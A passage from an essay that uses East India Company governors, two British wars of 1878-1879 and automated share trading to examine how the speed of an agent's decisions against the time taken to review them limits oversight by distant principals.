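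Erikson and Bearman put more of the blame for the company's commercial decline on Batavia. The Dutch concentrated control there, while the English company allowed its captains cargo space for their own trade between Asian ports. Using records of 4,572 English voyages, they show that captains who stayed longer in Asia to trade for themselves, against the directors' wishes, connected markets that had been largely separate. Officials in Batavia, meanwhile, concentrated on the profits they already had. They failed to pursue direct trade with China, an example Erikson and Bearman take from Adams, and Batavia became a centre of consumption and corruption. This is a real drawback of a local overseer, which can acquire interests of its own. But it explains lost trade better than it explains disobedience, and looser control also caused problems for the English company, as it later did with its servants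 in Bengal.

Some private trade served the companies and was not a failure of control. Nierstrasz (2008), in *In the shadow of the company*, a study of the Dutch company and its servants from 1740 to 1796, treats private trade as a way for the companies to attract recruits to dangerous work and supplement low pay. The directors also had a personal interest in abuses. *A Colonial Tragedy* describes them secretly selling appointments, from merchant to skipper. A principal who profits from the abuse may not want the control that Adams describes it as losing.

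### The same distance with different results

Adams's argument depends on the speed ratio having stayed roughly constant. The length of the return voyage did, at about eight months in both centuries. But the volume of reading grew, and the committee that compared reports with two-year-old instructions was slow, so T for routine matters may have lengthened. Nobody has counted the decisions, so d may have changed as well. R could have doubled within the margin of error of these estimates, and that might have caused some of the damage that Adams attributes to the English.

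Better evidence comes from the company's lower ranks. Wezel and Ruef (2017), in *Agents with Principles*, studied desertion in the personnel records of more than half a million of its seafarers between 1700 and 1796. Monitoring reduced desertion when the company treated private trade as a market activity under its own hierarchy. When it put private trade above the hierarchy, social bonds among the men were better at reducing desertion. The sea routes were equally long under both policies. Seafarers were not governors, and desertion is only one kind of disobedience, but the effect of monitoring evidently depended on what the company allowed its men to gain.

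The governors-general also differed in how much they left to the directors. Johan Maatsuiker took office in 1653, three years after the directors accepted Van der Lijn's resignation, and served until 1678, longer than any other governor-general. He depended on the same ships and the same season for letters home, yet he often left decisions to the directors, even on reducing the size of a fortress. He also sent them pages of news about the Mughal wars of succession. Pieter van Dam, the company's longtime chief legal officer, wrote that Maatsuiker had given his masters the greatest satisfaction.

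Maatsuiker may have agreed with the directors, in which case his good record is weak evidence that they could have stopped him. R is therefore not enough to judge how well oversight works. Van der Lijn and Maatsuiker had about the same ratio, but whether their decisions served the directors depended on what each man wanted and what he stood to lose.

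## The English East India Company's orders against gifts in Bengal, 1764-1766

The English East India Company had no central headquarters in Asia like the Dutch company's at Batavia. Until 1773 its councils at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay each dealt with the directors in London, and none clearly ranked above the others. In 1764 the directors ordered their employees to give up the gifts they took from Indian rulers. The order reached Calcutta early in 1765, before members of the council there accepted more than a million rupees from a new ruler and his circle. That August the company's governor, Robert Clive, acquired the right to collect Bengal's revenue, and the directors heard about it the following April. Slow communication explains why the directors had no say over the revenue, but not why council members accepted the gifts after the order had arrived.

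### Ships and drafts

The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee*, printed in 1773 after an inquiry into the company's affairs, gives dates for several voyages and letters. Clive sailed for his second term as governor of Bengal on 4 June 1764 and reached Madras ten months later. His letter from there, dated 17 April 1765, went by a French ship and took eleven and a half months to reach London. A letter from Bengal dated 30 September 1765 took at most seven and a half months, since the directors answered it on 17 May 1766.

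Most ships for England left between November and February. In *Letters from Fort St George 1756*, the Madras council mentions one ship leaving for Europe at the beginning of November and hopes to send another before the end of February. It was also growing anxious about the *Doddington*, which was overdue from England. Because a ship might never arrive, the directors sent copies of important letters on more than one ship. A packing list in *Records of Fort St. George* includes a third copy of their February 1756 letter, sent after two other ships had sailed with copies.

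The time the directors took to write a reply varied far more than the length of the voyage. In 1766 they answered the news about Bengal's revenue in under four weeks. After 1784 a government body, the Board of Control, had to approve their dispatches. According to *The East India Company 1784-1834* (Philips, 1940), the company's office rarely took less than six months to collect the papers and prepare a draft, and the Board usually kept the draft for another three or four. By 1807 the office was two years behind.

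For an act in Bengal in the mid-1760s, the review cycle T was about 16 to 19 months. The letter home took seven or eight months, preparing the reply about one, and the voyage out eight to ten. If the letter missed the winter ships, T could exceed two years. In 1807, the answer to a letter that waited its turn in the queue would have taken more than three years to reach India, even if the ships had sailed as fast as in 1765.

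### An order that arrived in time

In May 1764 the directors issued new covenants, the contracts that every servant signed. Anyone who took a gift in breach of the covenant had to pay it over to the company. The committee found that before 1765 nobody who received a gift had reported it directly to the directors. Taking gifts was also a habit, since Englishmen who approved a new nawab, the ruler of Bengal, had come to receive large payments each time the nawab changed.

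The covenants reached Calcutta early in 1765, around the time the nawab Mir Jafar died. The council recognised his son, Najm-ud-daula, on condition that he accept a chief minister of its choosing. Dodwell (1929), in *The Cambridge History of India*, thinks the council was right to settle the succession without waiting for Clive, though this angered him. But the council undermined its case by using the occasion to take presents, and it left the covenants unsigned for Clive to deal with.

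In mid-February the nawab's agent offered the governor, John Spencer, 900,000 or 1,000,000 rupees if he would leave things as they were. Spencer told his colleagues on the council, and they agreed to accept nothing while public business was unsettled and while the offers came through a minister they wanted to remove. They then sent deputies to the nawab's capital, Murshidabad, who got the treaty signed and the minister replaced. On about 8 March the new minister, Muhammad Reza Khan, brought them a promissory note. They sent it back, saying they would take a gift only from the nawab's own hands. About a week later they accepted it from the nawab at his public court.

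Two of the deputies, Ralph Leycester and Ascanius Senior, later told the committee who had received what. The sums below combine gifts from the nawab, the new minister and the Seths, a banking family. The witnesses disagreed on some details, including whether Spencer's gift came from the nawab or the minister.

| Recipient | Position | Rupees |
|---|---|---|
| John Johnstone | head of the deputation | 247,000 |
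| John Spencer | governor | 200,000 |
| Ascanius Senior | deputy | 160,000 |
| Samuel Middleton | deputy | about 120,000 |
| Ralph Leycester | deputy | about 110,000 |
| Charles Playdell, John Burdett and Mr Gray | council members | 100,000 each |
| Gideon Johnstone | not yet in the company's service | 50,000 |

The total is about 1.2 million rupees, roughly £140,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Leycester turned down another 100,000 rupees from the minister, in case he ever had to defend the man's appointment. He thought the nawab's gift was acceptable because it followed custom and bought no favour. Harry Verelst, a council member stationed at Chittagong, wrote to Middleton that he would refuse any such present, because approving a nawab was a public duty that deserved no reward. Leycester confirmed that the council did not tell the directors about the gifts.

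Clive reached Calcutta in May 1765. The directors had given special powers to a select committee of five that he headed, and one of his first acts was to make civil and military servants sign the covenants against gifts. According to Dodwell, the council had expected him to get the order withdrawn before he left England. He had grown rich from the revolution of 1757, when the company put Mir Jafar on the throne, and he still drew £30,000 a year from a grant of land revenue in Bengal. The council was wrong about him, but at least one officer signed on the assumption that the zeal would soon pass.

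Even so, the order took months to spread. Senior signed in early June. He had heard that new covenants were coming but said he had not known their terms. General John Carnac, the army's commander and a member of the select committee, gave the covenants to his officers at the end of July or the beginning of August and told them to sign at once, but delayed signing his own. He said that he signed in mid-September, but the document is dated 9 November. He accepted two gifts before signing. The first was 80,000 rupees from the raja of Benares, which he said he took before he knew of the covenants. The second was 200,000 rupees from the Mughal emperor in September, when he did know of them.

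The directors' delay therefore had little to do with the gifts of March 1765. Their order had already arrived, just as the Dutch directors' ban on blockading Surat had probably reached Batavia before Van der Lijn ignored it. Nobody in Calcutta was willing to enforce the order, and the council members had reason to think they would be rich before anyone objected. Because Clive was in Bengal, the recipients got a binding answer about three months after the gifts, compared with about 18 months for an answer from London.

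Some of them were punished after they returned home. In 1766 John Johnstone complained to the company's shareholders, in *A Letter to the Proprietors of East-India Stock*, that false reports had damaged his character and put his property in danger. Carnac fared better. The council and Clive both reported the emperor's gift in letters to the directors, who replied on 17 May 1766 that they would consider it. Seven years later a House of Commons committee could find no sign that the directors had done anything more, or that Carnac had handed over the money. The rule went unenforced in his case even though the directors had read and answered the report.

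### The diwani

In August 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's revenue. Clive had demanded it in return for Allahabad and the land around it. The emperor had little power by then, but his grant was still useful in diplomacy. The grant gave the company control of Bengal's finances while the nawab remained ruler in name. Dodwell explains that Clive wanted this arrangement partly because open rule might have provoked foreign governments and Parliament.

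| Date | In India | In London |
|---|---|---|
| May-June 1764 | Mir Jafar is nawab | The directors issue the covenants and Clive sails |
| February-May 1765 | The council installs a new nawab and its members take gifts | The council sends no report of the gifts |
| 17 April 1765 | Clive writes from Madras, before reaching Bengal | |
| August 1765 | The emperor grants the diwani | Clive's April letter is still on its way |
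| 29 March 1766 | The company has held the diwani for over seven months | Clive's April letter arrives |
| 20 April 1766 | | The first public news of the diwani arrives |
| 17 May 1766 | | The directors answer the letters of 30 September |
| early 1767 | The answer can reach Calcutta (estimate) | |

Even if the directors had objected in their first reply, the company would have collected Bengal's revenue for about a year and a half before the objection arrived.

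A few people in London benefited from hearing early. Clive's letters from Madras, partly in cipher, told his attorneys, including his relative and former secretary John Walsh, to buy company stock. The key to the cipher was at the company's headquarters, so a few senior directors learned of the instructions. The deputy chairman, George Dudley, admitted that they told neither the other directors nor the shareholders. In the three weeks before the public news arrived, the attorneys bought Clive £12,000 of stock, much of it at about 165. Later purchases cost 175 and 179, and the price then settled at 190 for some months. Clive denied that he had already decided at Madras to take the diwani.

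People in London had known for years that the company might come to rule Bengal, so delay does not fully explain how it did. *The Relations between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners* (Chandra, 1932) describes a letter that Clive wrote to the minister William Pitt in January 1759, urging the Crown to take over the government of Bengal. Walsh delivered the letter and, when Pitt hesitated, warned him that if the state did not take Bengal, the company would in time do so, if only for its own safety. In 1760 John Holwell, then acting governor, proposed that the emperor appoint the company permanent ruler of the province, but his colleagues gave him little support. The government had more than six years to form a view about Indian territory, far longer than any review cycle. However, the warning went to a minister, so it does not show that the directors had considered the question.

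Parliament began an inquiry in November 1766 but did not undo the grant. In 1767 it let the company keep its territories and revenues for two years in return for £400,000 a year to the state. Parliament could object only after the money had started to come in, which gave it a strong reason not to.

Muir (1915), in *The Making of British India, 1756-1858*, believed that the traders who built the empire neither planned nor wanted it, and that events pushed them into conquest. That is hard to reconcile with Clive's letter to Pitt or Holwell's scheme. Veevers (2015), in *The Early Modern Colonial State in Asia*, argues that servants neglected, resisted or subverted their orders in pursuit of private interests, and that Clive used his family network to gain influence over the directors themselves. Dodwell supports part of this, describing how Clive and a rival, Laurence Sulivan, bought stock to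 win votes at the company's meetings, and how Clive gained control of the company in 1764. If so, the directors who were supposed to oversee Clive partly owed their places to him, and faster ships would not have changed that.

### How many decisions in one cycle

The decision interval d is harder to establish than T. *Appendix Minutes of Evidence Taken of The Trials of Warren Hastings* reproduces part of the minutes of a Calcutta council meeting, or "consultation", on 17 January 1765, attended by Spencer, Playdell, Leycester and Burdett. By then the council had received the army commander's reply to orders it had sent on the 6th about terms for the emperor to sign. The council could therefore give its general an order and have his answer in at most eleven days, while its own superiors needed about 18 months.

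Three sets of records give a rough idea of the rate. Dodwell cites minutes of the Bengal select committee for 14 February, 28 February and 16 March 1765. He also cites minutes for four days between 11 and 27 September 1760, when the committee was arranging to replace Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Kasim. The council at Madras numbered its letters, and in the Madras Record Office's *Letters from Fort St. George, 1765* (1940), number 7 is dated 19 January and number 8 comes after the 26th. If the numbering began with the year, the council was sending about nine letters a month. The table takes T as 18 months.

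| What counts as a decision | Rate per month | R |
|---|---|---|
| One reportable decision a month, as assumed for the Spanish and Dutch governors | 1 | 18 |
| Select committee meetings that Dodwell cites, February-March 1765 | about 3 | about 50 |
| Select committee meetings that Dodwell cites, September 1760 | about 7 | about 130 |
| Numbered letters from the Madras council, January 1765 | about 9 | about 160 |

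The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four in either direction. Dodwell cites only the meetings that mattered to his story, so there were probably others, and the full council also met. One meeting could settle several matters. If the council and the committee together settled 20 matters a month, R would be 360. On the other hand, January was a busy month for letters because ships were leaving, and many of those letters must have dealt with routine business.

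Consequential decisions were much rarer. In the 18 months after February 1765, the council or Clive chose a nawab and his minister, gave the conquered state of Oudh back to its ruler for five million rupees, took the diwani, and set up a salt monopoly against the company's orders. That makes R about 4, and London's reply about the choice of nawab could not have arrived before the other three decisions were made.

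Officials in Bengal could also reverse a decision, with irreversible results, well before London could answer a letter about it. In April 1761 the council instructed its commander at Patna to protect Ramnarayan, the deputy governor there, whom Clive had promised in writing to keep in office. In June it agreed to his suspension. In September the governor, Henry Vansittart, ordered him handed over to the nawab, who took what money he could from him and put him to death. This took about five months, but a question sent to London in April would not have been answered until the autumn of 1762.

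### Reviewing what was already done

The directors could not control events, so they relied on general rules and on judging past acts. Rules worked badly when the directors wrote them with the last dispute in mind. Richard Becher, a company servant, described one such case to an earlier inquiry, whose evidence is in the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee*. In 1748 or 1749, a nawab demanded compensation for an Armenian merchant whose goods were on a ship captured by the British navy. Orders from home strictly forbade the Calcutta council to meet such demands. Becher supposed that the directors had sent these orders because the same nawab had taken 350,000 rupees from the company a few years before. The council obeyed for several months while the nawab stopped its trade and surrounded its outlying posts with troops, but then gave in.

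Servants could also argue that a rule no longer fit the circumstances. The company had barred its servants from Bengal's internal trade, mainly because it feared quarrels with the nawab. After the diwani, Clive reasoned that this fear no longer applied, and he used the profits of the salt monopoly to pay senior servants properly. He argued reasonably, since a ban on gifts would hardly hold if the men subject to it had no other way to earn a good living. The directors disagreed and ordered the trade abandoned as soon as they heard of it. Their order did not take effect at once, and Clive hoped to have it reversed when he got home, but they insisted and the monopoly ended. Later review worked here, though slowly, because a trading scheme can be wound up, but it could not help Ramnarayan.

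Parliament wanted more control than this. In 1783 a House of Commons committee said that the government in India must remain in "the strictest obedience to the Government at home". The company's chairmen were more realistic. In August 1829 they wrote to Lord Ellenborough, president of the Board of Control, that except on general policy and personal cases, instructions rarely reached India in time to be acted on. They still thought the work worth doing, because their judgments on past acts "serve ultimately as rules for the future guidance of their servants abroad". They also conceded that every check took time, so more thorough review meant slower answers.

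The philosopher John Stuart Mill did this work for 35 years. Mill's *Writings on India* (1990), with an introduction by the archivist Martin Moir, explains his job in the office of the Examiner, the official whose staff drafted replies to India. He joined in 1823, aged seventeen, and was soon in effect in charge of the correspondence about the Indian states that kept their own rulers. His drafts had to satisfy the Board of Control and then serve as statements of policy and principle for the governments in India. He had to learn to compromise on inessential points and stay calm when his superiors overruled him. Mill later defended parts of this system as good for India. In his *Autobiography* he recalled that his duties were intellectual enough to hold his interest. He added, in a passage he left out of the published text, that they had "nothing in them to produce anxiety", which fits a job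 that consisted largely of judging decisions other people had already taken.

The directors reviewed a large share of the letters they received. After 1784, according to Philips, they had every letter from India read aloud at their meetings, the Examiner's staff summarised it and gathered the relevant papers, and the office answered it paragraph by paragraph. At least thirteen directors had to sign each dispatch. It is less certain how closely the directors themselves examined the letters. They commonly voted on forty or fifty matters in one meeting, and in 1813 the Examiner, Samuel Johnson, said that he wrote replies on political subjects mostly without specific direction from them. Until 1804 he had handled almost all the correspondence alone, so one clerk did much of the reading. Between 1793 and 1812 the number of pages sent and received rose from 4,688 to 11,218, and by 1807 the careful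 reading was itself causing delays, as it had for the Dutch directors' committee in The Hague.

Reading most of the letters did not let the directors review most of the decisions, because they saw only what their servants chose to write down, and in 1765 the council left out the gifts. The directors could still make concealment risky by prosecuting it later. *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858* (Choi, 2016), an undergraduate thesis based on the company's letters and legal papers, finds that in later decades the company sometimes spent more on pursuing a dishonest servant than it could hope to recover. The thesis also repeats the historian H. V. Bowen's point that, before the telegraph, directors who did not know conditions in India had to trust the people they sent there. Prosecution years after an offence could still deter other servants,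 provided they expected to be alive, solvent and within reach of an English court when a case was brought.

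## Two British wars of 1878-1879, one with a telegraph and one without

In 1878 the British government could telegraph an order to India in a few hours, but an order to South Africa still spent about two weeks on a ship. That year the same cabinet tried to hold back an official in each place, and both officials took Britain into a war. Lord Lytton, the viceroy of India, sent a mission towards Afghanistan in September. Sir Bartle Frere, the high commissioner in South Africa, had an ultimatum delivered to the Zulu king's envoys in December.

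### From months to hours

Under sail, a letter between Britain and India took four to six months each way, according to *A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010), a history of communications in British India. In 1830 the steamer *Hugh Lindsay* carried mail from Bombay to Suez in 31 days. The letters crossed Egypt, the Mediterranean and Europe, and reached London 28 days later. By the late 1850s regular steamers had cut the journey to between four and six weeks.

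News of the Indian uprising of 1857 still took forty days to reach London, and the government hurried to pay for a cable through the Red Sea. The ships laid it too taut over the rocky bottom, and it broke before it carried a message. A land line through the Ottoman Empire opened in 1865, but clerks had to relay each telegram many times, and few of them knew English. In 1870 a British company completed a line that ran under the sea all the way. By the end of the century most telegrams made the trip in an hour or two.

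The table includes only travel time, not the time taken to write a reply. The assumed rate is one reportable decision a month, as for the governors in earlier centuries.

| Route between London and India | One way | Both ways | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail, round Africa | 4 to 6 months | 8 to 12 months | 8 to 12 |
| Steam and overland, 1830 | 59 days | about 4 months | about 4 |
| Steam and overland, late 1850s | 4 to 6 weeks | 8 to 12 weeks | 2 to 3 |
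| Land telegraph, 1865 | over 6 days | about 13 days | 0.4 |
| Submarine cable, 1870 | 6 hours | 12 hours | 0.02 |

By this measure the ratio under the cable was 500 to 700 times smaller than under sail. The real review cycle shrank much less, because ministers in London still had to decide what to say. If that took two weeks, T fell from about ten and a half months to about two weeks, a factor of about 22. From 1870, the time it took to correct a viceroy depended almost entirely on how quickly the cabinet decided.

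The new line sometimes failed. In December 1870 an anonymous customer wrote a letter to The Times, *The Post Office and the Telegraphs*, about trying to telegraph Calcutta. The cable had broken between Lisbon and Gibraltar, so the message would take five or six days, and the company was advising customers to send messages through Persia.

South Africa had no cable to Europe in 1878. A letter took three to four weeks between London and Cape Town, and four to five between London and Pietermaritzburg, the capital of Natal, according to *The Origins of the Anglo-Zulu War* (Cope, 1995), a doctoral thesis based largely on official and private papers. A telegram had to go by ship between Cape Town and Madeira, which took about two weeks. The total time varied, according to dates in Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. Frere's telegram of 8 January 1878 took 21 days to reach London, his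 telegram of 5 November took 18 (Hansard, March 1879), and another telegram took only 15 (Hansard, July 1879).

An exchange of telegrams with Frere therefore took 30 to 42 days, and an exchange of letters with Natal took eight to ten weeks. At one reportable decision a month, R was a little over 1 by telegram and about 2 by letter. Even without a cable, Frere got answers much sooner than Clive, who waited 16 to 19 months for them.

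### Lytton and the mission to Kabul

Britain and Russia were competing for influence in Central Asia, and in the summer of 1878 a Russian mission arrived in Kabul. Lytton wanted the amir of Afghanistan, Sher Ali, to receive a British mission too. The government in London approved the idea in early August. The plan can't have been a secret, because Hansard records that on 15 August a member of Parliament asked whether the amir had invited the mission or consented to it.

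| Date in 1878 | London | Lytton |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Approves a mission to Kabul | Prepares to send it |
| 15 August | Faces a question in the Commons about the amir's consent | |
| Before 21 September | Tells Lytton to wait, by Disraeli's account | |
| 21 September | | Has the mission march from Peshawar to the mouth of the Khyber Pass |
| Late September | Learns that the amir has refused it | |
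| 21 November | At war | British troops invade Afghanistan |
| 9 December | Brings the war before the House of Lords | |

The evidence that Lytton acted against London's wishes comes largely from the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli. He complained privately to the India secretary, Viscount Cranbrook, that Lytton had been told to wait until Russia answered a British protest, and to use the Kandahar route instead of the Khyber. Disraeli wrote this after the mission had failed, when he had a strong reason to blame Lytton. Lytton did have approval for a mission of some kind, so his offence was choosing its timing and route himself.

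Slow messages cannot explain this. An exchange by cable took about twelve hours, so more than seventy could have fitted into the 37 days between the question in the Commons and the march from Peshawar. Lytton made perhaps two consequential decisions in the seven weeks from early August, to demand a mission and to send it forward. Even if London had taken a week over every answer, R would have been about a third.

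Lytton knew less about Kabul than London knew about him. When the British mission set out, Sher Ali had already decided not to admit it but had not told the viceroy. The mission camped three miles short of the pass, and the Afghan commander there refused to let it through. Lytton's superiors could telegraph him any order, but they could not undo a public rebuff. *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of how the great powers acquired territory when local officials acted without orders from the capital, describes the same problem. It argues that once the agent has acted, ministers at home find it hard to back down, because money is already spent, the public supports its own side and national honour seems to be at stake.

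The cabinet gave the amir an ultimatum and then went to war. In his speech *The Afghan War* on 9 December, Cranbrook told the Lords how much he regretted having to lay the matter before them. The Conservative party's national organisation printed the speech as a pamphlet. Lytton had supporters in the cabinet, including Cranbrook, and within three months of the march the government was answering for his policy as its own.

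### Frere and the Zulu ultimatum

Frere went to South Africa in 1877 to carry out the colonial secretary Lord Carnarvon's plan to unite the British colonies and the Boer republics in one confederation. Carnarvon told him that "a strong hand is required". Frere came to think that the independent Zulu kingdom stood in the way. Carnarvon resigned in early 1878, and his successor, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, told Frere that he wanted a peaceful settlement with the Zulu.

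The immediate quarrel was over land between Zululand and the Transvaal, a Boer republic that Britain had annexed in 1877. A British commission reported in the middle of 1878, largely in favour of the Zulu. Frere received the report in July and withheld it from the Zulu king, Cetshwayo, until 11 December, when British envoys announced the award and presented the ultimatum. Cope considers the ultimatum "calculated to bring about war".

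London sent a series of messages to the contrary. The arrival dates in the table are estimates based on the usual transit times to Natal, 15 to 21 days for a telegram and four to five weeks for a letter.

| Sent from London | Message | Could reach Natal | What Frere had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1878 | Telegram: no decision yet on more troops, and a good chance of avoiding war | 20 to 26 October | Proposed an ultimatum, on 30 September |
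| 17 October | Troops refused, forbearance and compromise urged | 14 to 21 November | Seen messengers leave on or about 16 November to summon a Zulu delegation |
| 7 November | Troops refused again, with a plea to redouble his efforts for peace | 5 to 12 December | Seen an envoy leave on 4 December to deliver the ultimatum |
| 21 November | Troops granted, for defence and not for conquest | 19 to 26 December | Had the ultimatum delivered, on 11 December |
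| 23 January 1879 | Reply to his despatch of 10 December | 20 to 27 February | Started the invasion, on 11 January |

Frere's forces lost the battle of Isandlwana on 22 January 1879, the day before Hicks Beach wrote the last of these. A member of Parliament, quoted in Hansard for February 1879, said that Frere's despatch of 10 December arrived on 15 January, four days after the invasion began. The member read out Hicks Beach's reply, which explained that the government had not yet been able to examine the whole case. According to the official return that Cope cites, the war cost £4.9 million and killed 1,386 British subjects. It also overthrew the Zulu kingdom.

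The first two messages in the table could have reached Natal three weeks or more before the ultimatum, so delay alone does not explain what happened. Frere knew that the government wanted peace and went ahead anyway. Hicks Beach also tried to attach a condition to the troops, but when they landed, on the eve of the invasion, nobody was there to enforce it, and Frere's commander used them to invade.

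London also missed a chance to stop Frere. In his despatch of 30 September, he wrote that he would have to send an ultimatum if Cetshwayo did not hand over the sons of a chief named Sihayo. The sons had led armed men into Natal, seized two women who had fled there and had them put to death in Zululand. The despatch reached the Colonial Office on 1 November. Cope calculates that a telegram sent at once, forbidding any ultimatum without London's approval, would have arrived before the envoy left on 4 December, and perhaps by 16 November. Nobody sent one. Hicks Beach and his officials seem not to have noticed the remark, which was one sentence in a despatch almost entirely about Zulu threats. Frere seems to have forgotten it too, because he never cited it when critics accused him of hiding his plans.

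T was therefore just short enough for an answer to arrive in time. The failure was one of coverage, because someone read the page but missed the sentence that mattered, much as the Dutch directors missed the important business in Koenad's annexes. The press was quicker, and on 16 December members of Parliament asked about a Reuters telegram, printed that morning, that reported an ultimatum. According to Hansard for December 1878, Hicks Beach said he hoped that matters were not quite as bad as the telegram suggested. A message from the Cape took at least two weeks to arrive, so the report had probably left before the Zulu delegates heard the terms.

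Having missed the sentence, Hicks Beach had little use for the telegraph he did have, which saved time only when a telegram could overtake a ship already at sea. When he received Frere's telegram of 5 November on the 23rd, he did not telegraph back. He later told the Commons that his despatch of the 21st had practically answered it, and that a telegram to Madeira could not have caught an earlier mail ship.

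### Would a cable have stopped him?

On 3 November 1878 Hicks Beach wrote to Disraeli about Frere, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph". In parentheses he added, "I don't know that I could with one". *Inadvertent Expansion* quotes only the first remark, to show how slow communications freed distant officials.

There are good reasons to take the second half seriously. Frere had spent most of his career in India, and had long believed that a superior should praise or blame an officer afterwards and never require him to get permission first. Acting without permission had worked for him before. On a mission to Zanzibar, he threatened the sultan, without authority, that British ships would stop the slave trade there by force. The sultan gave in and the cabinet accepted the result. Hicks Beach was younger and much less experienced in government than Frere, which Cope thinks made him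 reluctant to give blunt orders.

A cable would also have carried Frere's own account of events to London faster. Cope argues that Frere sincerely believed Cetshwayo meant to attack Natal, and Frere treated small incidents as proof of it. In September some Zulu stopped a government surveyor named Smith at a river crossing, questioned him for an hour or two and took a few things from his pockets. Smith did not think it worth reporting. Frere told Hicks Beach that this and two other incidents were deliberate acts to keep up the terror that Cetshwayo thought he inspired. London's best check on Frere was a second informant in Natal, the lieutenant-governor, Sir Henry Bulwer, whose calmer letters were part of the reason Hicks Beach doubted the need for war.

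A cable to Natal could have shortened the argument. Between 30 September and 11 January, Frere took four steps that could lead to war: he proposed the ultimatum, called the Zulu delegation, had the terms delivered and invaded. That is about one step a month, the rate assumed above. With a cable, Hicks Beach could have asked what an ultimatum would contain and had an answer the same week. He could also have cancelled it on 16 December, when he read about it in the newspapers, 26 days before the invasion. But Frere would still have had to obey, and once the terms were public, Hicks Beach would have faced the trap that caught the cabinet over Kabul.

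Frere's defenders blame London instead. They say the government had encouraged his policy, then dropped it because of trouble in Europe and India and left him without troops. They have a point, since the Colonial Office had expected a Zulu war throughout the winter of 1877-1878, and Carnarvon had asked Frere only to postpone it. Cope replies that the commission's report gave ministers a new reason to think the Zulu were in the right. Frere could say he was following Carnarvon's wishes, but Carnarvon was no longer his principal.

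The two wars also affected each other. When Frere's first request for troops came, on 5 October, the cabinet had just learned that the amir had turned Lytton's mission away. Ministers feared that Russia would break its promises in eastern Europe if Britain were fighting in Asia and Africa at once. Lytton's crisis therefore made them keener to restrain Frere but left them less attention for doing so. The same government had picked both men, which helps explain their similar views. Frere had written a paper in 1874 in favour of a more active policy towards Afghanistan, and *The Times* published it in October 1878.

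Cutting R from about 1 to a small fraction did not stop a determined viceroy with friends in the cabinet. Two cases are too few to tell how often such a cut would stop other officials.

### The evidence that the telegraph centralised control

Headrick describes governments that used the telegraph to control events far away. During the Crimean War of the 1850s, a chain of land lines and short cables let ministers in London and Paris interfere in military operations. Lord Dalhousie, who governed India when the first lines went up there, wrote that messages between Calcutta and Bombay now took less than a day instead of a month. "What a political reinforcement this is!" he wrote. He meant his own power over the provinces, so the telegraph could strengthen a governor as well as the government above him.

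The best statistical evidence is in *Inadvertent Expansion*, which classifies 251 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took territory by force or pressure. In 55 of them, or 22%, people on the spot acted without authorisation from the capital. The share was 38% where the territory had no telegraph station linked to the world network, and 8% where it had one. Lines spread over time and reached nearby places first, so the difference might be due to date or distance instead. After adjusting for both, and for factors such as the strength of the state and whether a war was under way, the study still finds that a station lowered the probability of unauthorised action by 23 percentage points.

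This large effect makes it hard to argue that the telegraph changed little. But the study leaves out failed attempts, which are hard to find in the records, and notes that this may bias the result. A station may also indicate that governments were already interested in a place and would have watched it more closely even without the telegraph. The list of unauthorised acquisitions includes the Zulu kingdom, under September 1879, but nothing from Lytton's war. An official who provokes a crisis and then gets his government's approval for the conquest would count as having acted on orders, so the figures probably miss some ways an agent can force a principal to act.

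The list also includes ten unauthorised acquisitions in places that had a telegraph. According to the study, wires often stopped at the coast, ministers still depended on their agents for information, and an officer could ignore an order that arrived in time. Thomas Bugeaud, a French general in Algeria, advised burning instructions to avoid being tempted to read them. *Inadvertent Expansion* blames bad relations between soldiers and civilian governments, not slow messages, for Japan's conquest of Manchuria, which began in 1931, and the Italian seizure of the port of Fiume after the First World War. Manchuria is the study's last case involving a great power.

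Smaller states kept having the problem long after the telephone replaced the telegraph. *Inadvertent Expansion* cites data by Dan Altman and Melissa Lee in which about one in five attempts at conquest since 1950 may have involved soldiers acting without orders from their civilian superiors. That count includes failures, so it isn't directly comparable to the 8%. In January 1995, without their president's authorisation, Ecuadorian troops set up a position in a valley that Peru also claimed, and helped to start a war.

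## Automated share trading: the crash of May 2010 and Knight Capital in 2012

Trading programs raised the speed ratio, R, which telegraph cables had lowered by shortening the wait for an answer. The programs shortened the time between decisions, in some cases to less than a thousandth of a second. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while the staff tried to work out what was wrong. Regulators now rely heavily on rules that computers apply, because no person can check orders at that pace.

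### How a program places orders

An investor selling a large holding rarely offers all of it at once, because that would push the price down. Instead, a program breaks the sale into small pieces. Knight's program, a router called SMARS, received customers' "parent" orders and sent out one or more smaller "child" orders for each, depending on where it could find buyers or sellers. This description comes from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which sets out the findings against Knight by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share markets.

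Other programs also decide whether to trade. One common type buys shares that are rising and sells shares that are falling. Fortune (2020) quotes a 2017 estimate that investors who pick shares by their own judgment accounted for only about 10% of trading volume.

In each case the program is the agent, the firm or its customer is the principal, and the firm's staff are the overseers. If each order counts as a decision, the staff can't approve them one by one. At ten seconds per order, Knight would have needed about 15,000 reviewers to keep up with its faulty router. Even then, the reviews would have been too slow, because prices can move a long way in ten seconds. On 6 May 2010 one important price fell by more than 1% in about half a second.

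### The crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now). Their report, published that September, begins with a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

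The company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds or minutes, bought some of the contracts and then resold them, largely to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. According to the report, the company had once made a sale of similar size using a mix of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

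| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies is down about 1.5% on the day |
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:42 | The Dow is down about 3.9% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's computers halt E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, down 9.16% |
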